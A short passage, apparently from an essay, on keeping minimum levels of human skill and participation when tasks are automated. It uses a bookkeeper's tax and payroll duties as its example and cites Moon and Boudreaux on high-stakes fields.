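Floors can be combined with the person's own decision. The firm could run a withdrawal test, show the bookkeeper the results and let her choose which skills to keep up. She could then waive the floor on tax returns if an accountant is available to check them. Payroll is different, because the firm's other employees depend on it and haven't agreed to the risk. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes fields such as military applications and critical infrastructure, where one person's willingness to hand over a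 decision doesn't mean others should have to accept it.
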